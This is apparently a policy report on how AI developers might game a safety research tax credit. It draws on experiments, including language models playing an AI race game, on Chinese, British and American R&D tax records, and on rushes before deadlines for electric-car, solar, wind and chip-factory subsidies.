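Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. The Google models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but about half of its games did not resemble any common pattern of play. Human players showed all eleven patterns the researchers identified, while most models kept to a few.

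The researchers varied the prompt for five of the seven models while keeping the incentives nearly identical. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

A model can also choose a plausible move without understanding the game. When the researchers quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better.

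In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe moves put a player in front, so the leaders include many players who were already inclined to take risks. The same problem makes it hard to isolate the effect of falling behind in the human data.

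Governments could use simulated companies to test subsidy schedules cheaply before legislating. For now, the results would depend heavily on how the researcher described the company.

### From students to companies

The limited evidence on whether companies would behave like students playing for a few euros suggests that companies would hold back more. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and Chinese managers play firms whose output could lead a central planner to set them tougher targets. Both groups learned to hide their ability only gradually, and some participants never did. Raising the payments fivefold made people play more strategically from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and firms had little effect on the students, but it made the managers, who knew that situation from their jobs, more strategic.

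In the French experiment, four of the 14 talented workers facing a single owner showed their ability every time, and most of the learning happened in the first ten of 20 rounds. A developer files a tax return only once a year, so it has fewer chances to learn by trial and error. But its accountants can do the calculation before the first filing.

Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer (2015) at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if a low enough count could earn them a higher rate of pay later. Developers might similarly lower their baseline in the year before a safety credit begins. However, holding back is hard to measure in ordinary company data. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used yearly surveys of senior managers and executives from 2011 to 2019, shows that earlier statistical tests could detect the effect where there was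 none.

A developer can also hide safety research without changing it, by classifying some of it as product work. Players in the experiments had to do less work to hide. A talented worker in the food-stand game had to produce less, which cost 12.5 units, and an envelope stuffer had to stop stuffing. Developers would therefore lose less by hiding and would probably do it more often, but it would reduce real safety activity less than the experiments suggest. It would mainly distort the figures that officials use to set policy.

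Two other differences work against hiding. The owner in the game learns about the worker only from output, while a government can audit a developer, read its papers and talk to former staff. A developer may also want to report a lot of safety work to please customers, recruits or regulators, even if that reduces its future subsidy. No experiment has included both this incentive and the incentive to hide.

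### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has varied an announced change in a safety subsidy, but existing designs contain most of the parts needed for one. Pairs of players could run rival companies, as in the AI race, and divide a budget each round between speed and safety. They would receive a subsidy on the safety work they declared, and for a small fee they could declare speed work as safety work. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* offers a precedent for studying this misreporting. It compared how much people misstated their results in an anagram task under targets, piece rates and tournaments. The experimenters would see both real and declared safety work, which no government can do.

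Players would also need to be able to move safety work between rounds, at some cost, and to know when the race would end. Five groups would then cover the main questions:

| Group | What players hear at the start | Who controls the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | The subsidy lasts the whole race | The computer |
| Start | The subsidy begins halfway | The computer |
| End | The subsidy stops halfway | The computer |
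| Promise | The subsidy lasts the whole race | Another player, who can cancel it and keep the money |
| Deposit | The subsidy lasts the whole race | Another player, who loses a deposit by cancelling |

Comparing the Start and End groups with the Steady group before the halfway point would measure the anticipation effect, separately for real and declared work. Comparing Promise with Deposit would show how much difference a commitment device makes. The experimenters could later add a baseline to any group.

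Each group would need roughly 136 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap between the 10% and 60% risk groups in the AI race. Players in the same race influence each other, so it is safer to count each pair as one observation, which means about 1,360 racing players in all. Paying each of them the AI race's maximum of £7 would cost less than £10,000, and the players who control the subsidy would also need to be paid. Since Cooper and colleagues found managers more strategic in a familiar setting, a second run should recruit people who prepare companies' research tax claims.

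## What tax records show about reported research

Tax relief for research, which many governments give companies, is the closest large-scale parallel to a tax credit for AI safety. Decades of tax records show what companies reported as the rules changed, and in a few cases economists have estimated how much of the reported research was real.

### A threshold in the Chinese tax code

China's InnoCom programme lowers the tax rate of companies that officials certify as high-tech. To qualify, a company must spend at least a set share of its sales on research. Before 2008 that share was 5%, and a certified Chinese-owned company paid 15% tax on its profits instead of 33%. A reform in 2008 cut the ordinary rate to 25% and replaced the single threshold with three.

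| Annual sales | Research spending needed, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Under 50m yuan (about $7.75m) | 6% |
| 50m to 200m yuan | 4% |
| Over 200m yuan (about $30m) | 3% |

Each threshold is a notch. Suppose a company has sales of 1bn yuan, profits of 100m and a research budget of 25m. If it reports another 5m of research, it reaches 3% of sales and saves nearly 10m a year in tax, provided it also employs enough graduates and researchers, sells mostly high-tech products and passes a special audit.

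Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies piled up just above the research-share threshold for their size, a pattern economists call bunching. Without the tax break, the number of companies should change smoothly as the research share rises.

To measure the rise in reported research, they grouped companies into narrow bands by research share and fitted a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold, where the tax break should not affect companies' choices. They then extended the curve across the bands near the threshold to estimate how many companies would have been there without the programme. The number of companies missing below the threshold roughly matched the surplus above it. They compared the actual distribution with the curve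 to calculate the rise. In 2011 it was 25% for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones, among companies close enough to a threshold to respond.

The pile-ups moved when the law changed. Before 2008, companies bunched only at 5%. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates, did not bunch until the reform took away their special rates. They then bunched at 3%.

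To find out how much of the increase was real, Chen and colleagues looked at companies' other administrative expenses. Chinese companies report research as one part of their administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels office costs as research, its total stays the same and its other administrative expenses appear to fall. Those expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. At large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research a large company needs to qualify. Companies showed no drop at the thresholds for other sizes of company, and there was no sign that they understated their sales to raise their research share.

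The drop alone does not prove relabelling. A company might really have moved money from offices to laboratories, or started counting research it had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company decides whether to reach the threshold and how much of its reported research will be real. Relabelling becomes more expensive as the false share δ grows, because the tax authority is more likely to catch it:

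cost per yuan reported = (e^(ηδ) − 1) ÷ η

They simulated 30,000 companies and chose the values of η and the other parameters that best reproduced the real pile-up, the drop in administrative expenses and the productivity gap between companies above and below the threshold. They estimated η at about 6.8, which means that relabelling another yuan costs more than five times as much when a quarter of the reported total is already false as when none of it is.

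On average, 24.2% of the research spending that these companies reported was other spending relabelled as research. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and companies that found it hard to expand their research relabelled the most. Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median company.

By these figures, relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported research than of the total. If a company relabels 24.2% of what it reports and has raised its real research by 16.4%, its reported research has risen by about 54%, and more than two-thirds of that rise is relabelling. An official who judged a safety subsidy by the growth in reported spending could therefore greatly overestimate its effect, even if most of the reported work was real.

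### When a threshold beats an ordinary credit

Economists usually advise against notches because these thresholds give companies near them a very large reward and other companies none. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese programme with an American-style credit worth 20% of research spending above a baseline.

| Policy | Share of reported research that is relabelled | Tax given up, relative to the extra real research |
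|---|---|---|
| Chinese threshold | 24.2% | 2.5 |
| Credit | None | 0.15 |
| Credit | 13.85% | 2.5 |
| Credit | 24% | 4.13 |

The credit is far cheaper if companies relabel nothing, but it loses that advantage once they relabel about 14% of what they report. Most companies in the model already do about as much research as they want, so the credit leads them to do only slightly more, while the government also pays for everything they relabel. The last row implies that real research grew by only about 1.2%.

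The ranking depends on the assumption that relabelling is less risky under the credit than under the threshold. If the risks were equal, companies in the model would not relabel at all. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that, under the credit, the tax authority would have to spread its audits across every claimant instead of concentrating on the few companies that apply for certification. A safety credit for a handful of frontier developers would not have this problem. The Chinese result is therefore a reason to audit each claimant thoroughly, and only a weak reason to add a threshold to a safety credit.

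Bunching could not reveal how AI developers respond, since the method needs thousands of companies to draw a smooth curve.

### Error and fraud in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has measured improper claims more directly, by auditing a random sample. It first estimated error and fraud in research tax relief for 2020–21 at £336m, then raised the estimate to £1.1bn, according to MoneyAge's *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*. The new figure was 16.7% of all the relief. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), an economist's summary of the audits, notes that around half of all claims broke the rules in some way, but under 10% showed signs of fraud. Most of the faulty claims therefore probably resulted from carelessness, optimism or bad advice. The summary also cites the tax lawyer Dan Neidle's account of research claims based on footballers' wages.

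Until 2024 Britain had one scheme for small firms and another, called RDEC, mainly for larger companies. East Midlands Business Link's *HMRC gets tougher on R&D claims* reported the split between them for 2020–21. The later figures come from HMRC's annual reports, as covered by Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and two articles by the tax consultancy ABGI UK, *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025) and *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

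| Year | Error and fraud, all relief | Small-firm scheme | RDEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% (£1.1bn) | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% (£1.34bn) | – | – |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% (£759m) | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% (£493m) | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% (projected) | – | – |

HMRC credits the fall to several measures. Companies now have to tell it in advance if they intend to claim, and since August 2023 they have had to submit a form with more information about the research (Challinor (2025), in *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25*). HMRC also opened more investigations, and a change in the law merged most of the relief into a single scheme from April 2024.

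The effects of these measures are hard to separate. The largest fall was in 2022–23, before most of them were in force, although companies file claims after the year ends, so some would have had to use the new form. HMRC also changed how it makes the estimate. Nearly all the improvement was among small firms, and the rate for larger companies barely changed. The checks may have discouraged honest claims as well as bad ones. HMRC recently cut its estimate of small-firm relief for 2023–24 by about £920m, and ABGI UK points out that the annual report does not explain why.

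HMRC does not expect the rate of error and fraud to fall below 5.3%, and the National Audit Office again qualified its opinion on the department's accounts for 2025–26 because of the remaining error and fraud. ABGI UK suggests that the easy cases have been dealt with and that the rest depend on how the law is interpreted. A safety credit would have many such cases from the start, because much model training serves both safety and sales.

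The British figures count only claims that broke the rules, so they also leave out legal relabelling, such as moving a team into a qualifying category whose definition it meets. Under a credit with a list as broad as the one ARI proposed, companies could relabel a great deal while the official error rate stayed very low.

### The baseline in the American credit

Economists worried about relabelling from the start of the American research credit, which Congress created in 1981. Chen and colleagues trace the concern to Eisner, Albert and Sullivan, who asked in the title of a 1984 article whether the credit was an "incentive or disincentive". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the original credit paid 25% of research spending above a baseline, which was the company's average for the previous three years or half of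 the current year's spending, whichever was higher. Critics also objected that an extra dollar of research raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cancelled most of the reward.

Congress replaced the moving average in 1989. The new baseline was a company's research spending as a share of its sales from 1984 to 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. The baseline rose with sales, whatever the company spent on research. The reference years had already ended, so companies could not lower their baselines by spending or reporting less.

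This formula no longer works well. Almost every company that uses it is now subject to a separate rule setting the baseline at no less than half of current spending, so the 20% headline rate is effectively 10%. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit is no better at rewarding new research than a flat credit on all research. Companies also have trouble producing records from the 1980s. In 2006 Congress added a simpler alternative, which now pays 14% of spending above half of the previous three years' average. This partly restored the old problem that spending more in one year raises the baseline for later years, and the effective rate is about 8%. Even so, by 2014 companies were claiming 73% more through the alternative than through the regular credit.

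Frontier developers are growing so fast that a fixed 2025 baseline for a safety credit could be out of date within a year or two. Tying the baseline to revenue would help, but a developer whose revenue grew much faster than its safety budget would soon earn no credit.

Reported spending could also rise without more research if companies use the credit to pay the same researchers more for the same work. The Congressional Research Service raises this possibility, and wages made up 70% of qualifying spending in the American records in 2014. This seems a serious risk for AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce. A generous credit could bid up their salaries in its first few years and add little research until universities and companies had trained more people.

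### Sixteen temporary renewals

Congress originally scheduled the credit to end in 1985, then temporarily extended it sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. One obstacle to longer extensions in the early 1990s was a budget rule that required legislators to offset an extension's ten-year cost with higher taxes or spending cuts.

When the credit expired in June 1992, Congress did not restore it until August 1993, because President George H. W. Bush had vetoed two bills containing an extension for reasons unrelated to the credit. Congress then backdated the credit to the day it had lapsed. It let the credit expire several more times, most recently in the 2010s, and backdated every renewal except one, which left July 1995 to June 1996 uncovered.

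There is little direct evidence of how companies behaved during the lapses. Their best response would have been to carry on much as before. If the credit is worth 10 cents on an extra dollar of research and a company sees a 90% chance that Congress will backdate it, the expected credit is still 9 cents. Even the uncovered year is a poor test of what companies do when support really ends. Congress did not decide until August 1996, after the year was over, so companies did not know during the year that they would get nothing. Years of backdating may also have led them to expect it again.

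### The deduction that companies expected to keep

That expectation may have contributed to a sharp fall in research in 2022. For decades, American companies could deduct the full cost of research from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. The deduction was worth about $69bn in 2021, roughly three times as much as the credit. A 2017 tax law ended this from 2022. Companies then had to deduct 10% of the cost of domestic research in the first year, 20% in each of the next four years and 10% in the sixth. A company that spent $304m on research would save $6.4m in tax in the first year instead of $63.8m. It would get most of the rest later, but the delay reduced the total value to $53m.

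Legislators had included the change to make the 2017 law look cheaper and planned to undo it before it took effect. Business leaders also expected Congress to undo it, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). But Congress did not act in time. The manager of government programmes at the company Brewer Science admitted that "we really didn't plan for it".

Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, measured the effect by comparing companies whose accounting years ended at different times. The new rule first applied to companies whose year ended in December 2022. The comparison group was companies whose year ended in September, October or November 2022, which could still deduct all their R&D spending at once for that year.

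Research spending at the December companies fell by 4.5% on average relative to the comparison group. Among the most research-intensive companies, it fell by 11.6%, or $63.5m per company and $18.0bn in total. An earlier version of the study, by Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024), put the total at $12.2bn, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Companies short of cash cut their research, while those with easier access to money largely maintained it and reduced share buybacks and investment in equipment instead.

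An effect of this size is plausible. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the 2017 law raised the overall cost of research capital by only about 2.5%, partly because it also dropped a rule that had made companies shrink their deduction when they claimed the credit. Estimates of how strongly research responds to its cost would predict that research falls by 2.5% to 10%. The average fall is within that range, and the fall among research-intensive companies is slightly above it, perhaps because the sudden tax bills left some of them without the cash to continue.

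The measured fall may be larger than the real one for two reasons. First, companies in the comparison group knew that their own last year of full deductions was ending, so some may have moved research forward into it, which would widen the gap between the groups. Second, once research costs took six years to deduct, companies had a reason to classify an engineer's salary as an ordinary expense where the rules allowed, the reverse of the usual relabeling. If some companies carried that classification over into their published accounts, part of the fall in reported research came from relabeling.

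The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which suggests that the December companies did not rush research into 2021 to beat the deadline. This is some evidence that a known end date has little effect when companies do not expect the government to keep to it. The comparison cannot rule out that both groups rushed their research at the same time.

Congress restored the full deduction in 2025. There is no comparable estimate yet of how companies responded, but any company that foresaw the change had a reason to postpone research until it took effect.

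### Would developers game a credit?

Arbel, who proposes a safety credit with Eyal-Cohen, accepts that safety work is hard to distinguish from general improvements to a model. But he argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. Being caught would also damage their reputation. He models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Companies won approval for hundreds of such drugs over the following decades, even though the industry was already rich.

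The tax records suggest that borderline cases are a bigger worry than elaborate schemes, because a company can relabel spending just by resolving those cases in its own favour. In China, companies could easily exaggerate a little. In Britain, around half of claims contained mistakes, mostly without signs of fraud. An AI developer could likewise relabel existing work as safety research without redirecting any money. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the proposal, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), existing safety investment already amounts to little more than small budgets and "safety-washing".

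The comparison with orphan drugs is also weaker than it looks. Regulators must examine the evidence that a drug for a rare disease works before a company can sell it, but no regulator certifies that an interpretability project has made a model safer.

The Chinese simulations give Arbel's argument some support. The share of research that companies relabelled rose with the size of the tax break. At the 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A modest credit should therefore lead to less relabelling than a generous one, though it would also pay for less new research.

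The better defence of his view is that frontier developers are few and closely watched. In Britain, the error rate in the scheme for larger companies was between 3% and 4% throughout, compared with 11% to 24% among small firms. Large companies have professional tax departments and expect audits. But size alone does not prevent relabelling. The Chinese estimate of 24.2% comes from that study's largest companies, though most of them were far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and they faced far less attention from journalists and former staff.

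Reputation can restrain a developer only if outsiders can see what it claimed. American tax returns are confidential, so a doubtful claim might never become public. ARI's plan would require developers to publish their research findings, which would let outside researchers judge the work but not see how much the company had claimed for it. Congress could require each claimant to publish its total safety claim every year, along with its spending on product engineering and other model research. Auditors could then apply the Chinese test to a single company by checking whether another budget fell in the year that safety spending rose.

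## How investment moved around announced subsidy dates

Tax returns cover a whole year, so they are a poor guide to how quickly companies react to a date. Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars are easier to track because regulators and trade groups count them monthly or quarterly, and a petrol car cannot be reported as an electric one.

### The end of the American electric-car credit

Americans who bought a new electric car could once get a tax credit of up to $7,500. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that ended the credit years ahead of schedule. EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025) gives the last day as 30 September 2025, so buyers had less than three months to qualify.

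They bought quickly, and Cox Automotive, an industry research firm, estimated that electric cars took a record 10.5% of the market that quarter. Only about a third of the quarter's sales came in September, according to the monthly count in Vehicle Remarketing's *Q3 Electric Vehicles Sales Hit Record High*, so the rush must have begun in July or August. "People moved their purchases forward in time," the Harvard economist Elaine Buckberg said in Marketplace's *Why EVs are probably here to stay despite end of tax credits* (2025).

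| Quarter | New electric cars sold in the US |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 312,000 |
| July–September 2025 (credit ends) | 434,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 234,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 216,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 248,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 263,000 |

These are Cox's estimates, some of them published through its Kelley Blue Book brand. The two spring figures are calculated from the growth rates Cox reported, and the 434,000 is a revised figure that appears in AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In*.

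To measure pull-forward, an economist first estimates what sales would have been without the deadline and counts the excess. If the spring of 2025 was normal, the excess was about 122,000 cars. The next step is to subtract the later slump, but only part of the slump counts. Some people stayed away because they had already bought a car, and others because they would not buy one without the credit. Sales lost for the second reason do not come back. The economist therefore waits for sales to settle and measures the slump from the new level:

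cars moved in time = (settled level × quarters in the slump) − cars sold in those quarters

extra cars = excess before the deadline − cars moved in time

If electric car sales have settled at the summer 2026 level of 263,000 a quarter, the three quarters after the deadline fell short by about 90,000. Pull-forward from those quarters would then explain roughly 75% of the rush, and the rest would be extra sales or purchases that buyers would have made even later. But petrol cost well over $4 a gallon in 2026, which made electric cars more attractive, and nobody can observe where sales would have settled with cheaper petrol. If that level is 240,000, the shortfall was only about 22,000 and pull-forward explains less than 20% of the rush.

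The measured lasting effect depends just as much on the starting point. Electric car sales in summer 2026 were 39.5% below those of a year earlier, when the rush peaked, but only about 16% below those of spring 2025, before the law passed. *Simulating Trump EV Policy Change Impacts* (2026), a Harvard study, estimates that the 2025 law will cut electric cars' share of sales in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%, with 6.2 points of that drop due to the end of the purchase credits. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits* collects several studies estimating that around 70% of credit recipients would have bought an electric car anyway.

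New Zealand paid rebates on electric cars until the end of 2023. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) compares electric car registrations there with those in the Australian state of Queensland. Better batteries or cheaper models should affect both places, so the difference between the two trends isolates the effect of New Zealand's policy. After the repeal, registrations in New Zealand fell by about 72% relative to Queensland. Part of that fall happened because buyers had rushed to buy before the rebates ended.

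Queensland was an imperfect comparison because it ran its own rebate from March 2022 to September 2024. The estimate covers only two years before the repeal and eight months after it. It also cannot show how much of the 72% is lasting, because the rush inflated the baseline months.

New Zealand also charged a fee on petrol and diesel cars from 2022 to 2023. Many people rushed to buy those cars in March 2022, just before the fee began. The study found no abrupt change in registrations when the fee ended in December 2023, although buyers had a reason to wait for that date. People who need a car may find it easier to buy early than to wait. Developers can probably delay a research project more easily than they can bring it forward.

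### Scheduled cuts in German solar tariffs

A German household or company that installs solar panels can sell the electricity at a price called a feed-in tariff. The price depends on when the panels start working and then stays the same for 20 years. Germany has lowered the price for new installations many times, usually on a date that installers knew in advance.

Before one such cut in mid-2010, the regulator received 85,000 applications from January to May, an average of 17,000 a month, and then 50,000 in June, according to PV Tech's *Germany's solar capacity increased by 3GW in first half of 2010* (2010). In 2011 the rush came in December, before a cut in January, and *Germany sets new PV record after December rush* (2012) reported a record total of 7.5 gigawatts (GW) for the year.

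Subtracting the slump works badly here, because the next deadline usually arrived before the slump had ended. PV Tech's *Germany installs record amount of PV in 1H'12* (2012) reports that 1.71 GW was installed in the first half of 2011 and over 4.3 GW in the first half of 2012. Combining these figures with the yearly totals gives the following pattern.

| Half-year | New solar capacity |
|---|---|
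| January–June 2011 | 1.7 GW |
| July–December 2011 | 5.8 GW |
| January–June 2012 | 4.3 GW |
| July–December 2012 | 3.3 GW |

Installers hurried again in the first half of 2012, when a lull should have followed the December rush, because the government had announced that it would change the schedule. Installations that year totalled 7.6 GW according to Recharge, more than twice the top of the government's target range of 2.5 to 3.5 GW. Leepa and Unfried (2013), in *Effects of a cut-off in feed-in tariffs on photovoltaic capacity*, found that the cuts temporarily sped up installation but did not correct the over-investment. Falling panel prices presumably drove much of the growth in installations, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of each rush was additional capacity.

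For 2011, the German government had tried tying the solar tariff to the amount of newly registered capacity. The German Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* describes a rule under which the regulator would project a full-year total from March to May registrations and cut the tariff by up to 15% on 1 July if that total exceeded 3.5 GW. Thousands of households could not coordinate to keep the spring figures low, but three or four AI developers probably could under a similar rule.

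From May 2012 Germany replaced the large cuts with a reduction of about 1.8% a month. This still added up to roughly 20% over a year, but an installer who missed a deadline by a few days now lost 1.8% instead of as much as 15%. Installations later ran at around 300 megawatts (MW) a month, according to PV Tech's *German PV installations fall below 300MW for first time in four months*. Installers had added more than four times that much in June 2010.

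Much of the drop in volume came from the lower tariff itself. The better evidence for gradual cuts is that installations stayed fairly steady from month to month. Germany achieved this without removing the incentive to build earlier, which was about as strong over a full year as before, because gradual cuts kept everyone from aiming for the same week.

### From finishing a wind farm to starting one

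The American wind tax credit paid 2.2 cents for every kilowatt-hour a turbine generated in its first ten years. In 2012, turbines had to enter service by 31 December to qualify, and nobody knew whether Congress would renew the credit. Builders completed 8,380 MW in the last three months of that year, nearly two-thirds of the annual total, according to AltEnergyMag's *Extended U.S. Tax Credit Blows Fresh Air Into Wind Projects* (2013). Evwind's *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013* (2014) reports that completions fell from 13,131 MW in 2012 to 1,084 MW in 2013.

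The two years average about 7,100 MW. If that was the normal rate, companies moved about 6,000 MW into 2012, or 46% of what they built that year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the credit's expected end changed only when companies built wind farms, not whether they built them.

Congress renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013, so the slump happened while the credit was available. Companies had finished everything they could by December and had not prepared new projects, because they did not know whether the credit would continue. Restarting took much of the year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* also found falls of 76% to 93% in the years after earlier expiries. Even a renewal in time may not prevent a slump. RMI, an energy research organisation, attributes a 43% fall in 2010 to the threat of expiry, though the recession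 and cheap gas probably contributed.

The renewal also changed the test for the credit, so that a wind farm qualified if its construction began before 1 January 2014, however long it took to finish. Institute for Energy Research's *The Wind Production Tax Credit* (2013) describes the argument that followed over whether construction "begins" with physical work or with spending. The tax authorities eventually accepted either, and a company that had spent 5% of a project's cost by the deadline kept the credit.

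This led companies to rush to dig foundations and place orders before the deadline. The deadline gave them no reason to finish projects in 2013, which helps explain why so little capacity entered service that year. By December more than 12,000 MW was under construction, about 11 times what had entered service during the year, and the work continued into 2015.

Congress later phased the credit down by 20 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2019. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, said that the phaseout was the main reason for a rise in the capacity due in 2019. Cuts of this size were evidently still large enough for companies to hurry to beat them. Companies could also lock in a year's rate by spending 5% of the cost and starting work, so the capacity added in a given year is a poor guide to when they made their decisions.

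### The deadline for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 created a 25% tax credit for building and equipping semiconductor factories in the United States. A 2025 law raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after 31 December 2025. A company with $10bn of equipment ready in late 2025 could have received $1bn more in tax credits by waiting until January to put it into service.

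The increase did not change the law's other date, the 31 December 2026 deadline for beginning construction. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) reported on 26 November that the deadline still stood, although an extension had support from both parties. Park (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that two senators had introduced a five-year extension a week earlier. Congress could also let the credit lapse and extend it retroactively, as it often has with other tax breaks. The industry association SEMI (2026), whose members receive the money, warned that a lapse would threaten billions of dollars of planned investment.

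Holland &amp; Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a law firm's guide for claimants, explains the two ways to begin construction:

- A company can start significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation. Work that a supplier does elsewhere under a binding contract can count too. Planning, permits, surveys, site clearing and signing a contract do not count.
- A company can pay or incur at least 5% of the property's total cost.

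If the property enters service by the end of 2036, the company does not have to prove that it worked on it continuously. A company planning a $20bn factory could spend $1bn in December 2026 to secure a $7bn credit, then take ten years to build. If the cost later rises to $25bn, the $1bn is only 4% of the total and the company may lose the credit, so a careful company would spend more than the minimum.

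The chip maker TSMC held a groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December 2026, as AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* describes. The timing, 27 days before the deadline, may be a coincidence, since the company has expanded there continuously and announced this phase in the summer. Any rush of starts will show up in the figures for the end of 2026, but it will take years longer to learn how many of those factories get finished and how many would have been built anyway.

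Investment in the years before the law passed is easier to examine, and it does not look like a response to a subsidy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, notes that construction of electronics and electrical factories rose from an annual rate of about $7bn in early 2021 to $45bn in August 2022, the month the law passed. TSMC, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Intel had all announced or started large projects by the end of 2021.

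Cato concludes that the subsidy was not driving companies and that most of the investment would have happened anyway. The timing could also mean that companies expected the subsidy and built early to be ready for it. Cato argues against this because the credit excluded spending from before the law, which gave companies that expected it a reason to pause, but they sped up instead.

This is good evidence that demand for chips mattered more than the credit, but the argument about pausing is weaker than it looks. Companies with factories already under construction could claim the credit on whatever they spent after 9 August 2022. Machinery makes up a large share of a chip factory's cost, and companies buy it late. A company that broke ground in 2021 therefore lost the credit only on the early work and still earned it on most of the machines. It could start early without losing much, whether or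 not it was counting on the subsidy.

Cato also cites an analysis of the law's separate grants. Of the grant money that the analyst could match to a project, 65% went to projects announced before the law was signed. This includes 27% for projects announced before the bill was introduced and 38% for projects announced while Congress was considering it. Some companies may have announced projects during that second period because they expected support or wanted to encourage Congress to pass the bill, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether they were just following ordinary business plans.

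The construction measure also has a weakness because it includes battery plants, which were booming at the time for other reasons. Still, the main lesson for AI safety is plausible. If a government introduces a safety credit while developers are already expanding their safety teams, reported spending will rise after the start date even if the credit has no effect, so officials would need the earlier trend to judge the credit.

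### Locking in a safety subsidy

A safety subsidy that covered any project "begun" before its sunset would encourage the same response. A developer could file a research plan, hire one researcher or reserve some computing in the final week, and decide later whether to do the work. Under a 5% rule, a $5m reservation would secure a 25% credit on a $100m programme. A developer that has already signed long cloud contracts could designate part of them as safety computing, at no extra cost.

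A wind company earns no credit until its turbine generates electricity, and a chip company earns none until its equipment enters service. An inspector can check both. Research has no comparable moment of completion, so a developer could write a vague plan and, several years later, relabel work it was doing anyway to fit it.

Still, locking in support, a form of grandfathering, can help real projects. A chip maker that has poured its foundation keeps the 35% credit even if Congress lets the scheme expire the next day, and a five-year research programme would need similar protection.

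The main problem is how long the protection lasts. Ten years is reasonable for a factory, but an AI safety plan from 2026 would probably be obsolete long before 2036. A government could require developers to spend a quarter of the budget within the first year and name the tests, tools or papers they will produce, then cancel support for plans that fall behind. This would make it expensive to register a project without intending to carry it out, but would barely affect developers with real programmes.

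Whether a deadline applies to starting or finishing work also affects the quality of that work. When wind companies had to finish by December, they rushed construction. A safety credit for work completed by a fixed date would give researchers a reason to cut short experiments and publish early. A deadline for starting lets them take their time, but officials should not treat the surge of new plans as a surge of research.

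### Steep steps and gradual ones

A fixed schedule removes one cause of disruption. Wind companies had nothing ready to build in 2013 because they did not know in 2012 whether the credit would continue. If Congress had set the rate for both years well in advance, the companies could have prepared the next projects while they finished the current ones.

People still have reason to hurry when they know a subsidy will be cut. German installers rushed even though they knew the size and date of many of the cuts, and American car buyers rushed with no doubt that the credit would end. A company that fully believes in a deadline may even rush more than one that expects an extension, as American research spending in 2022 suggests.

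The size of each cut matters more. If a 25% safety credit ends on a single day, a developer that finishes a $10m project just before then gains $2.5m. If the credit instead falls by one percentage point every quarter, it takes just over six years to disappear, and finishing before any one cut gains the developer only $100,000. That would rarely justify hiring people sooner or ending an experiment early.

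The smoothing depends on the government keeping to its schedule. German solar surged in early 2012 because ministers were replacing one set of scheduled cuts with another. Markus Lohr, an analyst quoted in PV Tech's *German government cuts FiT from March 9*, complained that the existing mechanism had been working and needed more time.

Small steps also do little to stop developers from moving payments when doing so costs nothing. A developer can pay a cloud bill on 31 March instead of 1 April, and would do so for a single percentage point. Officials should therefore expect small bumps in reported spending at the end of each quarter, even if research continues at the same pace.

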